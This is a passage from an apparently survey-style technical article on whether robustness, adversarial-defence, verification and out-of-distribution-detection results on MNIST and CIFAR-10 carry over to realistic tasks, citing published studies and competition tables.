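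Even within Colored MNIST, scores depend on the settings. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on a differently built version, where a network trained in the ordinary way on 500 images scored 69% under changed colours, 13 points below a network that saw only grey images. With 2,000 images, it scored 90%, three points below the grey-image network. The 17.1% in the original experiment shows how badly a shortcut can fail, but it is weak evidence about typical shortcuts.

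### Equal scores, different failures

Several classifiers can reach the same test score by using different clues, and they can behave very differently under new conditions. The training data and the test score don't determine which of these classifiers a developer ends up with. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

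Mu and Gilmer tested six networks that all scored between 98.4% and 99.4% on clean digits. When they made the images brighter, the scores ranged from 10.4% to 98.1%. The network with the highest clean score, a capsule network, got only 19.7% of the brighter digits and 16.3% of the foggy ones right. An ordinary convolutional network scored 0.2 points lower on clean digits but got 91.7% of the foggy ones right.

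Those six networks differed in design or training method, and none was a safe choice for every condition. The network that did best on brighter digits got only 24.4% right when a stripe crossed the image.

A medical dataset shows the same problem with a shift that occurs in practice. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained large when the team averaged each design over ten training runs. Adding strong artificial variation to the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

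Miller and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is similarity between images from the same slide or hospital. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with altered copies of a few. The results scattered much more when they did this to the test images than when they did it to the training images.

### When the old score predicts the new one

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on changed data. For most changes, though not for the hospital images, the results lay close to a straight line on the same stretched scale that fitted the rebuilt ImageNet test set. The $R^2$ column gives the share of the variation in accuracy on the changed data that the line accounts for.

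| Familiar data | Changed data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of the same ten classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst-scoring region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
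| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |

These results are the main evidence in favour of ordinary test sets. The satellite and wildlife images come from real applications, and nobody designed their changes of time and place as a test. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data usually moved it along the line. For these shifts, a developer who improved the ordinary score would also have improved the score under the new conditions, which was the one that mattered.

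Models can lose a lot of accuracy even when $R^2$ is high. As with the rebuilt test sets, the size of the loss depends on the line's slope and intercept, so a developer has to test some models under the new conditions before using the line to predict the accuracy of others.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the line appears. Suppose that each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and that two classes are clouds of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in all directions. Under the new conditions, the centre becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the two accuracies then satisfy

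$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line that all classifiers share, so classifiers with the same old accuracy differ only in the second term. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given weights, so the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ and the points fall close to the line.

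The model also explains some of the failures, because it requires the change to be unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. In Colored MNIST the colour changes, and classifiers trained in the ordinary way rely on colour, so the second term is large. An attacker who knows the classifier can likewise choose the direction that lowers its score most.

Gaussian noise violates another assumption because it varies equally in every direction, while the pixels of a photograph vary together in certain patterns. The noise therefore damages some patterns far more than others. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10's images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

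Pretraining can also change the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch, but on the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line. A line fitted to older networks may therefore mislead a developer who switches to a pretrained network.

### Do these benchmarks contain shortcuts?

Some researchers took the straight lines as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the lines instead reveal a fault in the benchmarks. A benchmark can show the value of ignoring a shortcut only if the shortcut changes enough to hurt the models that use it. Those models then do well on the familiar data and badly on the changed data, so the two scores should not be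 strongly positively correlated. In most popular benchmarks they are, which makes those benchmarks unsuitable for this purpose. Colored MNIST is suitable, since the classifier with the best training score has by far the worst score under the new colours.

This argument is convincing about what the benchmarks can measure, but it doesn't show that shortcuts are common. Scores on the satellite images may follow a line because the shift between the two periods had little effect on any shortcuts the models had learned, which would be good for anyone who wants to classify satellite images.

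Stronger evidence comes from scoring groups of images separately instead of averaging over all of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several datasets and recorded which changed images each model classified correctly. They then used a program to search for a group of changed images on which the models that scored higher on familiar images did worse.

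In one test, models were trained on chest X-rays from four sources and tested on X-rays from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the familiar sources and accuracy on the new one was 0.86 over all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a group of 55,000 of them. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. With wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 over all the images from a new location and −0.77 on a group of up to 1,000 of them (16%), many of which showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras. In a collection of sketches, a program searching for such groups could find one only among about 6% of the images.

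A program that searches for bad cases will usually find some, so the team checked the groups on models that weren't used in the search, and the reversal held. Random groups of images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the program had not simply collected hard or mislabelled pictures. However, the check used new models on the same images, so it doesn't show how well anyone could recognise in advance which future patients belong to these groups.

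Bad labels can also reverse the relationship between scores on familiar and changed data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models that score better on familiar data do worse on changed data. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so a linear relationship found there may not hold for a less carefully labelled dataset.

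### How far to trust the prediction

Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* suggests asking which property of a benchmark survives a change in conditions, such as the order of the models or the level of their scores. The order is fairly safe to rely on when the scores of earlier, similarly trained models have already followed a line under the same change. The level is safe only if someone has also measured where that line lies. Neither gives the error rate for a particular group of patients or kind of weather, because the line describes an average over all the changed images.

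For a new hospital, camera or country, nobody knows beforehand whether models' scores will have a linear relationship with their scores on the original data. The easiest way to check is to label some images from the new place and test several candidate models on them. With 200 independent images, the standard error of each model's accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a tumour classifier that is guessing from one that is right 95% of the time. Thousands more images from the old hospitals would not distinguish them, because both score 95% there.

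## Do adversarial defences and formal guarantees carry over to realistic tasks?

Adversarial attacks differ from fog, blur or a move to a new hospital because an attacker deliberately looks for the change to an image that does the most damage. Many defences against such attacks were first tried on MNIST, and several proved much weaker or useless on CIFAR-10. Formal proofs have scaled better. Programs can now prove that some large networks give the same answer to every slightly altered version of a test image, but the proof doesn't cover new images that the system receives later.

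### Robustness to small pixel changes

Most of this research uses one definition of a small change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change every pixel by at most a limit $\varepsilon$. A classifier is robust on a test image if no allowed change makes it give a wrong label. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds:

$$A_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

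Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. When $\varepsilon=0$, the formula gives ordinary accuracy. The usual limits are 0.3 for MNIST, where the changes are easy to see but leave the digit readable, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, where they are hard to see.

Nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers usually run a program, called an attack, that searches for a harmful one. If the attack finds one, the classifier is not robust on that image, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a stronger attack can lower it.

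### Detectors that worked on MNIST

By 2017 several teams had given up on classifying altered images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. They began with an attacker who doesn't know that a detector is present, which is the easiest case for the defence:

| What the detector examines | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
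|---|---|---|
| The image, using a network trained on altered images | Catches 98% or more | Catches 70%, but also rejects 40% of normal images |
| Rarely used patterns of pixels | Works | Finds no difference |
| Similarity to training images, in the network's last hidden layer | Works | Fails |
| Patterns in the network's inner layers | Catches 62%, rejects 37% of normal images | Catches 56%, rejects 40% of normal images |
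| Whether the answer changes when parts of the network are switched off at random | Catches 75% | Catches 95% |

The similarity detector failed on CIFAR-10 because it rated 80% of the altered photographs as more normal than the originals.

The detector based on rare pixel patterns worked on MNIST because the digits sit in the centre of the frame, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. The attack program changed those pixels slightly, which the detector picked up. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. The detector failed on CIFAR-10 because its photographs fill the frame, leaving no border of zeros to check.

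MNIST was not always easier to defend than CIFAR-10. The last detector in the table did better on CIFAR-10, so a team that tested it only on MNIST would have underrated it.

Carlini and Wagner then gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence, and all ten failed. On MNIST, the two detectors that used an extra network had caught at least 98% of the altered digits, but an informed attacker beat them every time with changes only about 10% larger than before. The random switching was the hardest to beat. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers never to evaluate a defence on MNIST alone. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for now and thought harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary.

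### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training has lasted better than the detectors. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a single formula. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for its loss, training should find

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

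The developer looks for weights that minimise the loss when an attacker makes whichever allowed change maximises it. In practice, the training program takes a group of images, searches in several small steps for a change to each image that raises the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. It then repeats this with the next group.

| Accuracy | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
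|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary training, one-step attack | 6.4% | 32.7% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training, strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The method looks close to a solution on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the defended network still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images, even though the limit on the attacker's changes is only about a tenth as large. The method also raises the error on unaltered photographs from 4.8% to 12.7%, so a system that nobody attacks would make more than twice as many mistakes.

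The choice of attack matters as much as the dataset. Mądry and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network against only the one-step attack. The network classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack but 0.0% under a multi-step attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, deals with this problem by running the same set of strong attacks on every entry and adding results from attacks designed for particular models. It has evaluated more than 120 models. By 2021, one of its three best CIFAR-10 networks had an ordinary accuracy of 91.1% and a robust accuracy of 65.9% at the 8/255 limit. The robust accuracy is 20 points above the 2017 result, but an attacker could still cause a mistake on about one photograph in three.

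### Why near-binary digits flatter a defence

Most pixels in MNIST are almost completely black (0) or white (1), and the grey ones lie along the edges of the strokes. Suppose a program sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1 before classifying the digit. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7. The program sets these back to 0 and 1, so the attack can affect only the grey pixels between 0.2 and 0.8.

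The same defence, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1, doesn't work on colour photographs, whose pixels take values across the whole range. An attacker can push a pixel of 0.49 across the threshold with a change of 0.01, and the rounding would also destroy much of the picture.

Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network had learned something similar. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each did little more than ignore pixels below a certain brightness. When they built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, an attack still fooled it on every test image. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had more success rounding every pixel to black or white, and concluded that Mądry's defence did not do much better. The hand-built filters may have done worse because they suppressed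 changes to dark pixels but let changes to bright ones through.

Schott and colleagues also measured attacks by the total change to the image and by the number of pixels changed. By both measures, Mądry's adversarially trained network was as easy to fool as an undefended one. Even by the usual measure, the largest change to any pixel, the ranking depended on the limit. It was ahead at 0.3, but one of Schott and colleagues' own models would have been ahead at 0.35. The 0.3 limit is a convention, not based on a threat to any real digit reader, so the ranking at that limit is little help in choosing one.

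### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that considers every allowed change to an input at once and tries to determine whether any of them changes the label. It can return a proof that none does, a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time. The simplest method works out the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can reach.

Take an image with two pixels, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.2$, and a limit of 0.1. The first pixel can then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. The network's first layer has two units:

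$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2-0.3)$$

The sum in $h_1$ lies between $0.5+0.1=0.6$ and $0.7+0.3=1.0$. The sum in $h_2$ lies between $0.5-0.3-0.3=-0.1$ and $0.7-0.1-0.3=0.3$, so $h_2$ itself lies between 0 and 0.3.

Suppose the network chooses the correct class whenever $m=h_1-2.2\,h_2$ is positive. The bounds guarantee only that

$$m\;\ge\;0.6-2.2\times0.3=-0.06,$$

which proves nothing. But this estimate is too pessimistic. It combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.5$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1=0.7$, and one pixel can't have both values.

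The verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem at $x_1=0.6$. If $x_1$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, then $m\ge0.6-2.2\times0.2=0.16$. If it is between 0.6 and 0.7, then $m\ge0.7-2.2\times0.3=0.04$. Both lower bounds are positive, so the network gives the correct label for every allowed change.

Splitting also makes verification computationally demanding. A verifier often splits into cases when a unit, like $h_2$ here, may or may not be active. Thirty such units allow up to $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion. Good verifiers rule out most of them in large groups, but no known method avoids this exponential growth in every case.

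### The verification competitions

Developers of verifiers have compared their programs every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The next report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 13 programs and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are its results on some of the image tasks:

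| Task | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits slanted by a second network | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Small networks on MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network on TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
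| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Binarised networks on German traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16 has 138 million weights, so verification is no longer limited to small networks. But the table doesn't show how robust these networks are in general, because the people who proposed the problems chose which ones to include. For the CIFAR-10 transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify and images with known counterexamples. In some of the VGG-16 problems, the attacker can change only one pixel.

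The traffic-sign result mostly shows a weakness in the networks rather than in verification. Their weights are restricted almost entirely to +1 and −1, which suits small computers in vehicles. The two better networks classify over 95% of German test signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN still found a harmful change in 36 of the 45 problems. These problems use nine images or fewer, with limits on the change ranging from 1 to 15 (presumably out of 255 brightness levels). Only two other programs settled any of them.

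Verifiers can have bugs too. On the CIFAR-10 transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the overall winner. It may have had a better method for this task, but it also received penalties for ten answers on other tasks. The proposers had removed most images with counterexamples, so this set of problems is poorly suited to exposing false proofs. Another set contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, and even α,β-CROWN received one penalty there. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none in the main track, although its developers had created it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require every verifier to produce a proof that others can check.

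### How the cost grows

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation limit within which a network provably classifies each image correctly. A developer learns more from this than from robust accuracy at one fixed limit, because two networks with the same robust accuracy can have very different margins. For 12 small MNIST networks, the search took an average of nearly three hours of processor time per image (about 10,000 seconds). At that rate, checking one network on the full MNIST test set would take more than three years on a single processor core.

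On MNIST, these searches nearly always gave a tight answer. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required too much computation to produce dependable results, even with a faster, GPU-based verifier. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many input values as an MNIST digit, and a 64-by-64-pixel traffic sign has about 16 times as many. The networks are also larger, and adversarial training generally slowed verification further.

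Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, with up to 1,000 seconds of computing for each of 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images with a correct label and a completed proof:

| Dataset and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
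| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The first two rows show how unsettled images can obscure a comparison. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%, and the wide network's anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell which network is more robust.

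Provable robustness also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, these networks misclassify over 40% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 9% for the RobustBench network whose robustness has been tested only with attacks. Few buyers would accept that loss of accuracy unless they faced a determined attacker.

### Are small pixel changes the right threat?

In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that most of this research did not correspond to a real security problem. Real attackers seldom have to start from a given image and keep every pixel close to its original value. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

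Accidental faults can also change an image by more than the limit. The error rate under attack is therefore not a ceiling on errors from dust, glare or a loose camera, because an attack is the worst case only among changes within the limit. Moving a digit sideways switches some pixels between black and white, changing each by nearly 1, so a proof for changes up to 0.3 doesn't cover it. That shift was the most damaging corruption in MNIST-C.

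Defenders of the definition can reply that it sets a precise minimum requirement. If a change too small for people to see makes a traffic-sign classifier give a different answer, the classifier has a fault, whether or not anyone will exploit it. A counterexample is easy to check, and two laboratories that use the same limit are testing the same thing. Failing the test is a good reason to reject a system in a setting where small changes matter, but passing is a weak reason to accept one, because most failures in use may come from other kinds of change.

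Verifiers can also handle more meaningful changes, within limits. One set of 100 problems in the 2026 competition covers indoor photographs from a moving camera. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of them and found counterexamples in six, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. To simplify the task, the proposers also let each pixel vary independently over the range it takes during the movement, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera movement would produce. In the task with slanted MNIST digits, a second network generates the slant, so a proof covers only the slanted digits that this network can generate.

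Proofs are most useful where a system has few inputs and engineers can say what it must do for all of them. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers about the aircraft's situation. The rules it must satisfy cover whole ranges of those numbers and don't depend on test examples. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Nobody can write down the range of pixel values that covers every possible picture of a stop sign, so for camera systems engineers check small regions around particular photographs instead.

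### What a certificate leaves unproved

A certificate for a test image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ proves exactly this:

$$f(x')=y_i\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }\lVert x'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The certificate does not cover images outside the certified region. Two handwritten sevens nearly always have at least one pixel that is ink in one and paper in the other, a difference of almost 1, so a new seven will almost never fall within 0.3 of a certified one, even if the test set contains thousands of them. Two photographs of the same parked car, taken a second apart, can easily differ by more than 8/255 in some pixel.

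Generalising from certified test images to new images is a statistical inference, as it is for ordinary accuracy. If 66.0% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images have certificates, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so roughly 65% to 67% of new photographs from the same source should qualify too. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the provable limits for training and test images, which supports this inference. Like an ordinary test score, the 66.0% figure can't be assumed to hold for images from a different source. The best of the traffic-sign networks scored 96.5% on German signs, 88.2% on Belgian ones and 81.5% on Chinese ones, and certificates for German signs would not have revealed that drop.

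A certificate also assumes that the label is correct. If the label is wrong, the verifier can prove that the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the region. The proof usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers. Real computers round numbers, which can change the answer in very close cases.

Running the verifier on every new image while the system is in use would remove the gap between test images and new ones, if computing time allowed it. But because those images have no labels, the verifier could show only that small changes don't affect the answer, not that the answer is right. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels a pickup truck as an automobile may do so for every altered version of the image within the limit, and the verifier would then certify that answer as stable.

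## Do methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs and generating tests carry over?

A classifier that labels a pickup truck as an automobile does less harm if another program detects that the picture is unfamiliar and passes it to a person. Researchers usually test such detectors by mixing two datasets. Detectors that separate the two well can still fail on unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. Similarly, several methods for choosing and generating test inputs rank differently on MNIST or CIFAR-10 than on driving data or a company's own images.

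### Confidence as a warning sign

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data did not contain. The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. A network's last layer gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the top score rises from 2 to 4, its probability becomes 94%, so a modest change in the raw scores can make a network look almost certain. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed treating an input as unfamiliar if its largest class probability $p_k$ falls below a threshold.

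They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. The familiar image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

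AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working system needs one. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs will wrongly reject this share of familiar ones:

$$\Phi\left(1.645-\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

A detector with an AUROC of 99% rejects 5% of familiar inputs, one with 95% rejects 25%, and one with 85% rejects 57%. A detector whose score looks high can therefore reject more familiar inputs than most operators would tolerate.

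Hendrycks and Gimpel got these results with a plain network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs in grey | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
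| MNIST | notMNIST (characters from typefaces) | 85% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 95% | 72% |

The MNIST network classified Gaussian noise as a particular digit with 91% confidence on average. The detector still worked fairly well, because the network was usually even more confident about real digits.

The detector did worst on printed characters, which a form-reading machine is far more likely to receive than photographs of animals. With a score of 85%, it would have to reject more than half of all real digits to catch 95% of the printed characters. Omniglot's handwritten characters were much easier to detect, though they also resemble digits, so it is hard to predict by eye which inputs will cause trouble.

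### The same dataset pairs in 2026

Researchers used a second dataset as the source of unfamiliar images for practical reasons. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work on anomalies often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, and Hendrycks and Gimpel made evaluation easier by reusing existing datasets. It became common to test MNIST networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street.

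In both pairs, the two datasets are easy to tell apart because their images differ greatly. A shirt in Fashion-MNIST fills much more of the frame than a pen stroke in MNIST, so even a count of bright pixels would separate many of the images. The house numbers in SVHN share no subject with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. A detector can do well on such pairs and still fail to flag a new kind of vehicle as unfamiliar.

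Researchers still use them. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that estimate how much evidence they have for each class. The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUROC. A random detector's score on this measure equals the share of test images that are familiar, so the columns below can't be compared with each other or with AUROC, but the methods within a column can. All the detectors in the table use the largest class probability.

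| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST against Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout averaging | 99.3% | 96.6 | 82.8% | 51.4 | 45.6 |
| Prior network (KL-PN) | 99.0% | 98.4 | 27.5% | 44.0 | 61.4 |
| Original evidential network | 98.2% | 98.1 | 83.6% | 78.9 | 84.3 |
| R-EDL | 99.3% | 99.3 | 90.1% | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| New method (GEDL) | 99.6% | 98.5 | 90.2% | 89.3 | 88.3 |

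All five methods are within three points of each other on the MNIST pair, but up to 45 points apart on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The prior network beats the original evidential network on MNIST but barely learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, a failure that a developer could not have predicted from the MNIST results alone.

Some of the spread may come from differences in training, because Liu and colleagues took the older methods' results from published papers or used networks that others had released. The new method's lead over R-EDL on SVHN is also uncertain, since its score varied by about three points between runs.

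### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Generative models offer a more direct way to spot unfamiliar images than a classifier's confidence in its label. They learn the distribution of the images themselves, so a detector can reject any image to which they assign a low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers from the SVHN dataset a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own images, so such a detector would have rejected the wrong ones.

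A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has learned that each of an image's 3,072 pixel values varies independently around an average of 0, with variance 1. The log-likelihood of an image $x$ is then

$$\log p(x)=\text{constant}-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{3072}x_i^2 .$$

For a typical training image, the sum is about 3,072. For images from another source with half the variance, it is about 1,536, so their log-likelihood is about 768 higher. A plain grey square would have the highest log-likelihood, although the training data contain nothing like it.

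Nalisnick and colleagues' models were far more complex, but seemed to capture low-level statistics of this kind rather than what the pictures show. They proved that, for one version of a model called Glow, the effect would persist whatever weights it learned. They also note that generative models can be useful detectors if the images are scored or the models trained in other ways. The finding rules out plain likelihood as a safe test of familiarity. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, supposedly an easy pair to tell apart, were hard enough to reveal this fault.

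### Unfamiliar classes that resemble familiar ones

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs near if they resemble the training data and far if they are very different. Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments with text already suggested that near inputs are harder to detect. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, the confidence detector had an AUROC of 80% on tweets but only 61% on blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

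In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then showed it dogs. Their detector measured how far each image's features, the network's internal description of the image, were from the nearest class average in the training data, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. Its AUROC was 53.7%, hardly better than guessing. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'.

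Li and colleagues argue that this problem is built into detectors that rely on an ordinary classifier. These detectors check whether an input has unusual features or whether the classifier has low confidence in its label, which is different from checking whether the input comes from a new source. A classifier may have low confidence on a familiar input, such as a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and high confidence on an unfamiliar one, such as a picture of a dog.

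Networks trained on ImageNet have the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images by their features. Even with examples of both, which no real detector has, the classifier could not fully separate them on the harder datasets. Limiting the distance measure to the most useful features raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them well without knowing what inputs the system will receive. Larger networks, more training data and combinations of several networks did not remove the problem.

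The criticism is convincing for new classes but less damaging if the aim is to catch mistakes. A postal machine should send an ambiguous digit to a clerk whether or not the digit is familiar. A network's confidence is quite good at identifying its mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which uses this confidence, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. It is much less reliable for mistakes that the network makes with high confidence. A developer who expects unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data can test for them by leaving whole classes out of training, as Li and colleagues did with dogs.

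### Neuron coverage

Detectors work while a system is in use, whereas software testers try to find failures beforehand. Several of the testers' methods for neural networks are modeled on methods for ordinary programs. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line of code they never run, so programmers measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run.

In 2017 the makers of a testing tool called DeepXplore applied the idea to neural networks. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input raises its output above a threshold $t$. If $a_j(x)$ is the output of neuron $j$ for input $x$, the neuron coverage of a set of tests $T$ on a network with $N$ neurons is

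$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\,j : a_j(x)>t\ \text{ for some } x\in T\,\}\bigr| .$$

Take a network with two input pixels and four neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2-0.3),$$
$$h_3=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_1+x_2-1.5)$$

With a threshold of 0.25, four tests in a row give these results:

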